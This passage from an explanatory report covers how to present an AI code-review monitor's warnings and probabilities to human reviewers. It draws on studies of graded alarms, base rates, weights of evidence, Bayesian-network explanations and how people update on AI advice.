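A monitor usually calculates a score and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The flag looks the same whether the score barely passed or was far above. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm display, which has several levels of warning according to how likely the danger is. Suppose the code monitor gets a second, higher threshold that divides its existing flags in two:

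| Warning | Faulty changes flagged, out of 100 | Sound changes flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | 60 | about 50 | 55% |
| Low level | 30 | about 445 | 6% |
| Both together | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

The monitor still raises 585 warnings and is no better at finding faults, but the reviewer can now start with 110 warnings that contain two-thirds of the faults it caught. Using the earlier time estimates, investigating these takes 110 hours and saves 1,200. Investigating the low-level warnings takes about 475 hours and saves 600, so they are barely worth investigating. If the reviewer overlooks 30% of the faults in them, the saving falls to 420 hours, which is less than the time spent.

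Sorkin and his co-authors tested their idea on only four people and found a benefit only when the workload was high. Wiczorek and Manzey later ran a larger experiment with the simulated chemical plant. One version of the system had only one kind of alarm, which was right 43% of the time. The graded version divided the same alerts into red alarms (right 88% of the time) and yellow warnings (right 29% of the time). According to Wiczorek and colleagues, people answered about 70% of the alarms in the ungraded version, compared with 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings in the graded one. The cry-wolf effect persisted with grading, but it shifted to the yellow warnings, which were more likely to be false.

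Some participants in that experiment could check the raw data. When the alarm had only one level, they checked it 92% of the time. When warnings were graded, they checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. This left them more time for their other task, and they made no more errors. But in the code review example, a reviewer who blocked every change with a high-level warning without investigating would reject about 50 sound changes to stop 60 faulty ones.

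Wiczorek and colleagues then tested whether another level would help. They gave each of 44 students one of three displays, none of which let them check the containers. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty.

| Display | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
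| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two warning levels than with one, and fewer still with three, because they repaired fewer sound containers. The response rates may explain why they did not miss significantly fewer faulty ones. In the two-level display, about 15 of the 30 faulty containers had a yellow warning. Students left 40 of the 52 yellow warnings unanswered and could not tell which were true, so they would have missed about 12 of those 15 faults. With the single alarm, they would have ignored about 13 faults.

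This experiment doesn't show how people treat low-level warnings when a miss has serious consequences. Participants lost two points for either kind of error, as in the earlier study by Manzey's group, so their best choice was to ignore warnings that were right 18% or 29% of the time. Code reviewers who know that a missed fault will take up twenty hours might be more careful. But only 6% of the low-level warnings in the code-review example are right, so reviewers would have to investigate about sixteen of them to find each fault.

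Grading may also have worked partly because it acted like a single alarm with a stricter threshold. Students with three alert levels treated yellow almost like green. Manzey's laboratory later tested a single, stricter alarm against the graded displays. Its users missed the fewest faulty containers of any group, even though it failed to sound for more of them, because they responded to nearly every alarm.

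A stricter single flag would not suit every team. If the code monitor raised only its high-level warnings, 40 of every 100 faults would go unflagged, and the team would have no weaker warnings to check when it had time. Those weaker warnings help only if someone investigates them, though, and grading the warnings may not make up for the extra alerts that a low threshold produces. In a dissertation on cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at a tracking task and a memory task, and that a three-stage alert did not offset the harm from the lower threshold.

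### Which base rate should the display use?

The percentages for the code monitor all assume that 1% of changes are faulty. The table adds two other rates, with the monitor performing equally well at each:

| True share of changes that are faulty | Single flag is right | High-level warning is right | Low-level warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 54.8% | 6.3% |
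| 5% | 48.6% | 86.3% | 26.0% |

A screen that always showed 15.4% would overstate the probability almost ninefold in the top row and understate it by a factor of three in the bottom row. Grading the warnings makes some decisions safer when the base rate is uncertain, because the probability of a fault after a high-level warning stays above the 5% break-even point in every row, whereas the probability after a single flag falls below it when faults are very rare.

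The test set is a common source of the wrong base rate. Developers need plenty of faults to test a monitor, so they may use a set in which half the changes are faulty. On that set, 95% of the flags would be right. That figure is accurate for the test but should not appear on a reviewer's screen. It can be corrected by dividing the odds that a flag is right by the odds of a fault in the test set, then multiplying by the odds of a fault in real use. Here the fault odds are 1:1 in the test set and 1:99 in real use, so 18:1 becomes 18:99, which is 15.4% again. The correction works only if the monitor performs as well on real faults as on test faults, and it may not if the developers planted faults that were easy to spot.

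The most useful base rate comes from changes like the one under review, such as those by the same agent in the same part of the codebase. But such a narrow class contains few changes, and estimating the rate of a rare fault takes many. Suppose a team audits 300 changes at random and finds no faults. If 1% of changes were faulty, this would happen about one time in twenty, so the team can't rule out a rate of 1% or conclude that the rate is as low as 0.1%. The probability that a flagged change is faulty could then be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, and the screen should show that range.

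A team can avoid estimating the base rate by recording what share of investigated flags turn out to be right. This measures the predictive value directly, but only if the investigated flags are typical. The result will be too high if reviewers open only the suspicious-looking flags, and too low if the team counts flags dismissed without investigation as false alarms.

Old records also become misleading when the agent or the codebase changes, and the number of flags barely reveals this. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the monitor still raises about 509 flags per 10,000 changes instead of 585, but only 9 are right instead of 90. Reviewers' impressions may not correct the error. People tend to think that a frequent cue predicts an outcome better than an equally accurate rare one. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, interprets this as a second kind of base-rate neglect, but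 that theory is still untested.

When nobody knows the base rate well, the screen could show the lowest base rate at which an investigation is worthwhile. With the costs assumed here, the single flag is worth an hour's investigation if more than about one change in 340 is faulty. The reviewer then only has to judge whether faults are more common than that.

### When the AI has learned the wrong base rate

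People can absorb a wrong base rate from the AI system they use. Von Felten and colleagues tested this in the diagnosis experiment mentioned earlier. Each of the 46 participants judged 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue, and 60 with an AI trained mostly on dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each version was right exactly half the time, so differences in visible accuracy could not explain differences in reliance.

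When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced version and 12% with the dengue-heavy one. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced version and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. Advice from the dengue-heavy version also doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced version. Over the session, participants became more likely to choose dengue in their first answers, before they saw the advice.

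The drift towards dengue fits the researchers' view that the AI's skew and people's base-rate neglect reinforce each other, but participants did not neglect dengue's rarity much at first. Their first answers favoured a cold over dengue, and the two diseases they failed to separate were colds and influenza. The low figure of 12% may also reflect attention to the base rate. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, and much of the dengue-heavy version's advice was "dengue". Someone who took the base rate seriously would have rejected that advice, even when the experiment counted it as correct.

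The "balanced" AI's training data did not reflect real base rates either, since a third of the cases were dengue. The probabilities from a code monitor trained on balanced data would need the same correction as the test-set figure.

The researchers used synthetic patients, and they acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has just seen, could explain part of the pattern. They also changed their analysis of the combined bias after registering their plan, so they treat those results as exploratory. They described the base rates only in words and did not show participants a probability with the advice. They suggest using icon arrays to make base rates visible, but they did not test whether showing dengue's rarity next to each diagnosis would have stopped the drift.

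## Does it help to show which evidence moved the probability?

A reviewer who sees only the probabilities before and after a set of warnings can't tell which warning moved the probability. A display can put the base rate and each piece of evidence on separate lines, with a number for how far each one moves the odds. In a recent experiment, people who saw the reasoning broken down were much better at answering questions about it than people who saw only the probabilities. But even experienced practitioners tend to ignore the line for the base rate, and the total can be far too high if two pieces of evidence overlap.

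### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule in its odds form multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence. For a code change that sets off two alarms, with likelihood ratios L1 and L2:

posterior odds = prior odds × L1 × L2

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log L1 + log L2

Each of the last two terms is a weight of evidence. A positive weight makes the hypothesis more probable, a negative weight makes it less probable, and evidence with a weight of zero is irrelevant. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and credits the statistician I. J. Good with popularising it. The paper gives two equivalent readings of the weight. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu,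 then fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it. Both statements are true whether flu is rare or common.

In base-10 logarithms, the code-review example looks like this:

| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: 1% of changes are faulty | 1:99 | −2.00 |
| The monitor flags the change | 18 | +1.26 |
| The second check raises an alarm | 6 | +0.78 |
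| Total | 108:99 | +0.04 |

A total of zero means even odds, so +0.04 is slightly better than even, or 52%. Adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by ten, and adding 0.30 doubles them. A total of −2 is therefore about 1%, −1 is 9%, +1 is 91% and +2 is 99%.

The two alarms keep the same weights whichever comes first, although their effects in percentage points change with the order. Evidence for and against a fault is also on the same scale. If the monitor had stayed silent, its line would have been −0.98, which correctly makes silence slightly weaker evidence than a flag. (Certainty factors, under their original definition, made it look several times stronger.)

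The table also makes it easy to change the base rate. A reviewer who knows that 5% of changes to this part of the codebase are faulty can replace −2.00 with −1.28 and leave the other lines alone. The total becomes +0.76, or 85%. With the costs assumed earlier, an investigation is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 5%, which is also −1.28 on this scale. With the original base rate of −2.00, the evidence has to add up to more than 0.72 to justify an hour's work. The flag alone easily exceeds this, and the second check alone barely does.

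To use these weights, the reviewer needs a feel for log-odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that people have one, citing an 1885 finding that people's confidence is proportional to log-odds, a 1966 experiment in which people were less biased when they answered in log-odds than on an ordinary scale, and theories about how the brain encodes evidence. But an intuitive feel for log-odds doesn't necessarily enable someone to read them. When the researchers asked ten machine-learning practitioners how familiar they were with log-odds ratios, the average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. A screen could avoid the problem by drawing the weights as bars, or by printing the likelihood ratios in words, such as "18 times as common among faulty changes".

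### When two warnings are really one

Adding the weights gives the right probability only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. If the second check is an exact copy of the monitor, the probability should stay at 15.4%, but a table that adds another +1.26 for the copy totals +0.52, or 77%. Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

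Real checks usually overlap only in part. Suppose the second check still fires on 60% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones overall, but tends to be fooled by the same things as the monitor. Among changes that the monitor has flagged, it fires on 65% of the faulty ones and 40% of the sound ones. Its weight has to be worked out within that group:

log [P(second alarm | first alarm, faulty) ÷ P(second alarm | first alarm, sound)] = log (0.65 ÷ 0.40) = +0.21

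The correct total is −2.00 + 1.26 + 0.21 = −0.53, so the probability of a fault is 23%. Someone who added the full +0.78 instead of +0.21 would get 52%.

With overlapping evidence, the weights also depend on the order of the lines. If the second check comes first, it gets its full +0.78, and the monitor's flag gets only +0.69. The total is the same, but a reviewer would reach a different conclusion about which check moved the probability more. It's simpler to put both alarms on one line. Both fire on 58.5% of faulty changes and 2% of sound ones, so the combined weight is log (58.5 ÷ 2), or +1.47. A team can measure those two percentages directly, without deciding how to split the weight between the alarms.

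Monitors that explain themselves in prose are likely to present the same evidence more than once. If a language model gives five reasons for suspecting a change, and all five come from the same odd-looking line of code, they are worth little more than one reason. A reviewer who reads that line and is also alarmed by it may count it again.

### An evidence table for indigestion

Doctors had a display of this kind in the 1980s. David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones described GLADYS, a system developed in Glasgow for patients with indigestion. For a possible diagnosis, it listed the symptoms for and against, each with its weight. It added these weights to a starting score that reflected how common the disease was, and converted the total into a probability. Because symptoms often go together, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones used logistic regression to reduce weights that would otherwise have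 counted the same information twice.

Spiegelhalter recommended the idea to machine-learning researchers in a 2018 lecture, and *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a program that classifies breast tumours. In one case, the base rate and the tumour's radius and area each counted slightly against cancer, but the program predicted cancer because two features describing the shape of the cells counted very strongly in favour. A doctor who disagreed would know which measurements to check. The paper argues that explanations should always show base rates separately from evidence, because people are known to reason badly about the two when they are combined.

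Most popular explanation tools mix the evidence with the base rate. LIME and SHAP, which score each input by its contribution to a model's output, explain the posterior, which already contains the base rate. Separating the two requires the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. Many models never calculate this, so someone has to estimate it from samples of the model's behaviour. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that such estimates improved with more samples and became worse with more inputs. But both the model and the estimates in that test assumed that the inputs were conditionally independent, so the test couldn't measure how much overlapping evidence would distort the weights.

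A model may also have too many inputs to list. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping related inputs, or hiding any input whose weight falls below a threshold, and they mention Good's rule of thumb, a threshold of 2. Hiding inputs below that threshold would be risky in code review. In natural logarithms, a weight of 2 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, so the threshold would hide the second check, even though that check raises the probability of a fault from 15% to 52%. In base-10 logarithms, it would hide the monitor's flag as well.

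### Ten practitioners and a news classifier

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2021) watched ten machine-learning practitioners use such a display. The practitioners were chosen at random from 41 survey respondents and had between one and twenty years of experience. They thought aloud as they worked and spent an average of 1.7 hours on the study.

Participants first took a tutorial of about 40 minutes on log-odds, weights of evidence, groups of inputs, and step-by-step explanations. They then examined a model that sorted news articles into six categories, such as business or lifestyle, using 59 facts about each article. The display showed the weights as coloured bars, sorted by size, and the prior and total in a separate panel. Participants could view inputs individually or in groups, and could see categories ruled out all at once or in steps, as a doctor might first explain why a disease is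 viral and then why it is flu. They answered questions such as which aspects of an article contributed most to the prediction and why the model had not chosen certain other categories.

Most participants understood the weights but not the priors. Seven of the ten struggled with the tutorial's section on prior probabilities, which took up a third of their tutorial time on average. Most of them ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. This is discouraging because the main argument for the display is that it keeps the base rate visible, and these were professionals who had just spent over ten minutes on the subject.

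Participants did correctly answer the later questions in which priors mattered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have used the priors indirectly, for example by reading the class probabilities on the screen. If so, they didn't need to understand the prior to answer, though they would need to understand it to replace it with a better one.

Some participants confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two answered incorrectly as a result. A code reviewer could make a similar mistake with a line such as "lines deleted: −0.4", where the minus sign means the number of deletions makes a fault less likely. Wording such as "counts against a fault" would prevent this.

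Seven of the ten people accurately answered the questions that called for step-by-step explanations, and one compared the explanations to a story of how the model reached its prediction. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to do better. The study had only ten people and no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the weights helped more than a plain probability would have. The questions were also about why the model made its prediction, while a reviewer needs to know whether the prediction is right.

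### When evidence works through a chain

Evidence often bears on the question only indirectly, but a table of weights treats all of it as direct. In a Bayesian network, where arrows link each variable to the ones that depend on it, evidence about one variable can change the probability of another several arrows away.

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) give a small example in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, a paper from around 1990 that went online much later. Harry is visiting someone's house and starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. He then notices small paw marks on the furniture, which a cat or a dog could have left. Then he hears a dog bark in the next room. The problem is to judge how likely it now is that he has a cold.

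The network's prior probabilities are 8% for a cold and 10% each for a cat and a dog. The sneeze raises the probability of a cold to 52%. The paw marks lower it to about 27%, because they suggest a cat, and a cat would explain the sneezing. The bark raises it again to about 44%, because a dog would explain the paw marks. If Harry had heard the dog before he noticed any paw marks, the bark would not have changed the probability of a cold. So no fixed weight for "dog barks" could be right both before and after he sees the paw marks.

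Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about problems like this one. Most could say fairly easily whether each discovery made a cold more or less likely, and they hardly ever used numbers. The participants used two strategies, and Henrion and Druzdzel turned each into a method for generating explanations.

One method follows the direction of each influence through the network. For the bark, the explanation has four steps:

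1. The bark is evidence of a dog.
2. The dog helps to explain the paw marks, so a cat becomes less likely.
3. Without a cat, an allergy is less likely.
4. An allergy is now a poorer explanation for the sneezing, so a cold becomes more likely.

The program multiplies the signs of the steps to find the overall direction. Steps 1 and 3 are positive. Steps 2 and 4 are negative because each links two competing explanations, so when one becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely. The two negatives multiply to a positive, so the bark makes a cold more likely.

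The negative steps are examples of explaining away, and Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when it happens. Take two causes, A and B, that are independent until someone observes their common effect, C. Then compare two products:

P(C | both causes) × P(C | neither cause) and P(C | only A) × P(C | only B)

If the first product is smaller, learning that A is present makes B less likely. In this network, a cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and nothing else causes it. The first product is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the second is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a cold explains away an allergy. If the first product is larger, learning that A is present makes B more likely. For example, a fire needs both fuel and a spark, so someone who sees smoke and then finds fuel should become more confident that there was a spark.

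These four steps are easy to follow and to dispute, but they don't show how much the probability changed. A reader can't tell whether the bark raised the chance of a cold by one percentage point or seventeen. Henrion and Druzdzel acknowledge this limitation. Their method also works only when the variables are yes-or-no and the network has at most one route between any two of them.

The other method compares complete stories. After the sneeze, it gives these:

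| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Harry has a cold and there is no cat, so he has no allergy | 47% |
| Harry has no cold and a cat has caused an allergy | 48% |
| Less likely stories, all of which include a cold | 6% |

The program adds up the stories that include a cold to get 52% (the figures are rounded). It then explains why the top two stories are so close. A cold is much less likely than no cold, which counts against the first story, but no cat is much more likely than a cat, which counts in its favour. The explanation includes the base rates without requiring the reader to know what a prior is.

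The number of possible stories grows very quickly with the number of variables, so the program lists only the likeliest and groups the rest on one line. Henrion and Druzdzel say that two to four stories often account for most of the probability. They also suggest listing some unlikely stories with severe consequences, such as a patient's death. A code monitor could likewise list an unlikely story that ends in data loss.

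The program described the final 44% as "fairly unlikely", which few people would say of something close to an even chance. Henrion and Druzdzel mention that an initial evaluation found such explanations valuable, but they give no results.

### Which explanations do people say they understand?

Later researchers invented many more ways of explaining a Bayesian network but tested few of them on people. In *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), Raphaela Butz and her colleagues surveyed participants on how well they felt they understood four of them. The four were a set of competing scenarios, a method developed for criminal cases; a graph of arguments for and against a conclusion; a list of the most important evidence and the variables through which it acts; and a verbal description of the most probable state of the whole network.

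In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, Butz (2024) reports that people often think in scenarios, as Henrion and Druzdzel had observed. People found short sentences or arguments easier to understand than tables with additional probabilities. Most found the graph of the network easiest of all, although it could be misinterpreted, and Butz advises against relying on it alone. In a further study, people preferred alternative scenarios that they could control.

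The preference for sentences over tables suggests that a column of logarithms may be a poor way to show reviewers the evidence. But sentences can also contain misleading numbers. In one of Butz's methods, the program builds an argument from steps such as "this patient has high blood sugar, so is probably not taking insulin" and "this patient is not taking insulin, so probably has diabetes". The first step has odds of 13.5 to 1, the second has odds of 2 to 1, and the program multiplies them to give the argument a strength of 27. Butz cautions that this is not the odds of the conclusion. A doctor who saw a strength of 27 next to "diabetes" could easily read it as the odds and believe that diabetes was 96% likely, when the last step supports only 67%.

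### Testing what people understand

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, tested people's understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers. They recruited participants in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone took a tutorial on Bayesian networks and had to get at least half of its questions right to continue. The 124 people who completed the study took a median of 54 minutes and earned 25p for each correct answer.

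The questions were about two small networks based on invented stories. In one, a skin condition called Dermascare might come from visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen, and people who visit the beach are also more likely to use the sunscreen. All participants saw the network and its probabilities. One group saw only these and a key to terms such as "moderately increases". A second group also read an explanation, a third saw the network coloured and animated to show the same information, and a fourth had both.

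The explanations showed how much each finding changed the probability and how much of that change came through each route. For example, learning that someone used sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen use suggests that the person went to the beach, which adds 32 points, while the direct effect of the sunscreen subtracts 4. The explanations also covered findings that change each other's effects, as the dog and the cat do in Harry's case.

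The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were than in the group without explanations:

| Question | Text | Colour and animation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this finding matter? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How does one finding change the effect of another? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| By which route does the finding have its effect? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These are large improvements, of 21 to 51 more correct answers per hundred questions. Text and pictures together were clearly better than pictures alone for the first type of question. Nyberg and colleagues also report that the combination was better than text alone for questions about routes, but the p-value for that comparison in their detailed results is 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

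However, the explanations contained the answers, so participants could often find the right option by matching its words to a sentence on the screen or its colour to the key. The group without explanations couldn't work out most of the answers, because Nyberg and colleagues had removed the feature of ordinary network software that lets people add a finding and watch the probabilities change. The comparison would have been fairer if they had kept that feature.

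Some questions required people to combine the explanation with what they knew about the network. One asked what would happen if they also learned that the patient had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. A reviewer faces a similar task when adding a fact that the monitor doesn't have. None of the three explanations produced a detectable improvement on these questions. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to limited training, which may be right, but a reviewer on a busy team may not get more training than these participants did.

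Giving effects in percentage points also has a drawback, because the effects may not add up to the total change. Nyberg and colleagues measured each finding's effect with all the other findings already known, so that the order wouldn't matter. In the code-review example, this method would give the flag +46 points and the second check +37, a total of 83, although together they raised the probability by only 51 points. Weights of evidence would add up correctly here, but fewer people know how to read them.

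### The general public and a car accident

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, also from 2025, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín ran a study based on people's own opinions of an explanation. They too recruited 124 people on Prolific. They analysed the answers of 88, after removing three submissions by hand, eight people who finished in under 15 minutes, and 25 who scored below four out of five on a quiz about the introduction.

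Each participant saw one of two car accidents. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about ten thousand dollars. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first rated the prediction by itself, then rated an explanation that traced the evidence along two routes through the network, in words and in a diagram.

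Most people said the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that it significantly improved understanding and trust, but their design can't show this. The ratings before and after the explanation used different statements, so they can't be compared directly. Everyone saw the two versions in the same order, and nobody was asked a question about the accident that would have revealed a misunderstanding. The quiz came before the explanation, so it measured what people had learned from the introduction.

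The written comments are more useful. Before the explanation, many participants wanted to know how much each fact had contributed, especially when the facts pointed in different directions. A table of weights would show this. Some asked where the initial probabilities came from. After the explanation, several complained that the words and the diagram didn't match. The text explained the reasoning one step at a time, while the diagram showed only the final probabilities. The text described one of the two routes as "weakly" raising the chance of severe damage, but in the diagram that chance had more than quadrupled. Both could be correct, since the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence and not just that route, but a reader would have trouble working that out.

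### Do graphs help or mislead?

Butz found that people like graphs but misread them. Some participants in Babakov and colleagues' study thought the text helped more than the flowcharts, and some found the flowcharts overwhelming. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the coloured network answered questions about routes roughly as well as those who read the text. They did somewhat worse on questions about how much a finding mattered, though that difference could be due to chance.

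These results conflict less than they seem to, because the graphs differed. Butz's advice is about the plain structure of the network. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, the group without explanations also had a plain network and did worst on all three types of question in the table. The successful graphs used colour to show how much each finding and each arrow mattered.

Babakov and colleagues' quiz shows some of the ways people misread a plain network. An arrow from "lung cancer" to "X-ray result" means that the cancer affects the X-ray, but evidence can travel the other way, since an abnormal X-ray makes cancer more likely. The introduction had explained this, yet 15 of the roughly 120 people answered that an abnormal X-ray couldn't affect anything else because no arrows led out of it. A reviewer who made this mistake would conclude that failing tests can't be evidence of a fault, because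 the arrow runs from the fault to the tests. On a different question, 42 people misidentified what a node stands for, most of them choosing a probability or an arrow.

The studies also differ on how much numerical detail people want. Butz's participants preferred sentences to tables of probabilities, while some participants in Babakov and colleagues' study wanted more precise figures than the explanation gave. People in three of the studies wanted to control the display, for example by changing the evidence or switching between levels of detail. None of these studies tested whether such control improves understanding. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with the breast cancer puzzle, having to assemble the diagram themselves made people less accurate.

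### An explanation for someone with forty flags to check

Participants in these studies spent between half an hour and nearly two hours learning about and using a display, but a reviewer may have two minutes for each flag. Reviewers would have to do most of their learning once, in advance, and an animated network is probably too slow for routine use. Nyberg and colleagues also say their explanations suit only small networks, because the explanations describe every arrow.

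A shorter version could keep the parts that people used successfully. It would state the probability of a fault, then give the strongest evidence for a fault and the strongest evidence against it in one sentence each, with overlapping warnings combined. It would need to give the base rate in a sentence such as "one change in a hundred is faulty before any warnings", since even practitioners had trouble when it was labelled as a prior. It could link to the full table of weights for reviewers who want to substitute their own base rate.

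If the evidence has a plausible innocent cause, describing the two most likely scenarios may be more useful than any list of weights. Suppose a code change fails its tests, which can only happen because of a fault in the change or a server outage. One change in a hundred is faulty, a fault makes the tests fail 90% of the time, and the server is down for 2% of test runs, all of which fail. The most likely explanation, at 69%, is that the change is sound and the server was down. The next, at 31%, is that the change is faulty and the server was working. A reviewer who sees these two scenarios knows to check the server log. If the server was down, the probability of a fault drops back to 1%, and if it was working, the change must be faulty.

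## How should an AI's probability be combined with the reviewer's own judgement?

A reviewer who opens a flagged code change usually forms their own opinion of it, which they must then combine with the monitor's probability. How they should do this depends on how much evidence the two share. If both are based on the same suspicious line, the monitor's warning should not change the reviewer's opinion, but if they are based on different evidence, the combined probability can be much higher than either alone. Even experts find this difficult. In one experiment, radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them, partly because they treated its reading of an X-ray as unrelated to their own.

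### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a reviewer sees that a change removes an input check. Such removals are 18 times as common among faulty changes as among sound ones, so the reviewer's estimate that the change is faulty rises from 1% to 15.4%. The monitor has also flagged the change, and its flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the monitor reacted to the same removal, its flag adds no new evidence, like the copied alarm described earlier, and the estimate should stay at 15.4%. A reviewer who multiplies the odds by 18 again gets 77%.

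Multiplying would be correct if the monitor had used unrelated evidence, such as a failed test. Many real cases fall somewhere between the two:

| Why the monitor flagged the change | Likelihood ratio of the flag for someone who has seen the missing check | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The same missing check | 1 | 15.4% |
| Partly the missing check, partly other evidence | 3 | 35.3% |
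| Unrelated evidence | 18 | 76.6% |

In every row, the reviewer's own estimate and the probability the monitor displays are both 15.4%. A reviewer who averages them gets 15.4% each time, which is correct only in the top row.

It's also possible to count the base rate twice. Both estimates of 15.4% start from the fact that 1% of changes are faulty. If the reviewer and the monitor used independent evidence, the formula for combining their estimates is:

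combined odds = reviewer's odds × monitor's odds ÷ prior odds

Multiplying the two sets of odds counts the base rate twice. Dividing the product by the prior odds corrects this and gives 77%. Someone who skipped the division would get 3% and conclude that two warnings make a change safer than one.

### Firm opinions and bare recommendations

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how people revise an opinion after reading an AI system's recommendation. The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the recommendations, and people usually can't see it. The experiment showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 people in the United States. Participants estimated the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21, read a message saying either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their estimate. More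 accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus.

The experiment produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates. In 79% of them, the second estimate was the same as the first. The average change depended heavily on what people had thought to begin with:

| First estimate that the person was over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
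| 45% | Over 21 | +8 points | +24 points |
| 55% | Under 21 | −8 points | −32 points |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | −20 points | −7 points |

The top and bottom rows cover everyone who started within ten points of 0% or 100%, and the middle rows cover everyone who started within ten points of 50%. The last column is the starting estimate shown, updated using the AI's true hit rates and assuming the AI's evidence was independent of the person's.

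People changed their estimates most where Bayes' rule requires a small change, and changed them little where it requires a large one. When the AI agreed with a firm opinion, the average change was less than one point.

The large changes may have been sensible. Bayes' rule treats the first estimate as sound, but these first estimates were poor. The median participant had an average squared error of 0.267, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% for every photograph. Many of the firm opinions must have been wrong, and a person who suspects their own might be wrong has good reason to become less confident when the advice contradicts it. Overall, people still gave the advice too little weight. The AI was right about 76% of the photographs, while participants were on the right side of 50% for 62% of them before the advice and 66% after.

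Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how accurate the AI was. These participants read at the start that it was right about 76% of the time, and each recommendation came with a reminder that it correctly labelled 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. The pattern of changes and the accuracy of the final estimates were much the same with or without this information.

One reason may be that people already had a fair idea of the AI's overall accuracy. Both groups later estimated it at 67% or 68% on average, so they had no large error to correct. Another may be that the 83% and 70% are hit rates, whereas participants needed to know how often a recommendation was right. Because half the people in the photographs were over 21, an "over 21" recommendation was right 73% of the time and an "under 21" recommendation 80% of the time. Participants who had seen the hit rates estimated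 these figures at 71% and 62%, which put the two recommendations in the wrong order. They may have mistaken one kind of rate for the other, although people who hadn't seen any rates made the same ranking error. Participants didn't learn what share of the people were over 21, so they couldn't have worked out the right figures.

### Why a distorted Bayes' rule doesn't fit

Economists often describe imperfect updating with a version of Bayes' rule that gives the evidence and the prior adjustable weights:

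log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

If b and d are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. If b is below 1, people underreact to the evidence, and if d is below 1, they neglect the prior. Kovach and colleagues estimated b as 0.51 and d as 0.78, with a small extra term for a general lean towards "over 21".

With those values, someone who starts at 2.5% and reads "More likely Over 21" should rise to about 10%, but the real participants rose to 32%. Someone who starts at 45% should rise by about 17 points, but the real participants rose by 8. Other weights don't fix this mismatch, because multiplying the odds changes a probability a lot near 50%, very little near 0% or 100%, and not at all at exactly 0%.

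The rules that fit better don't use a likelihood ratio. One is weighted inertial updating, which Kovach and Tserenjigmid developed earlier with Adam Dominiak. Under this rule, people take "More likely Over 21" to mean that the probability is at least 50%. People whose estimate is already at least 50% don't change it. Everyone else moves part of the way to 50%, and the best fit was 56% of the way. Someone at 2.5% goes to 29%, close to the 32% that Kovach and colleagues observed. The rule predicts too small a change for someone at 45%, but a version in which people can read "more likely" as a stronger claim, such as "at least 68%", corrects this.

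Another rule, the contraction rule, assumes that everyone's belief moves a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief for that recommendation, here 85% for "over 21". It predicts the large changes well but wrongly predicts that someone at 95% will become less sure after the AI agrees with them.

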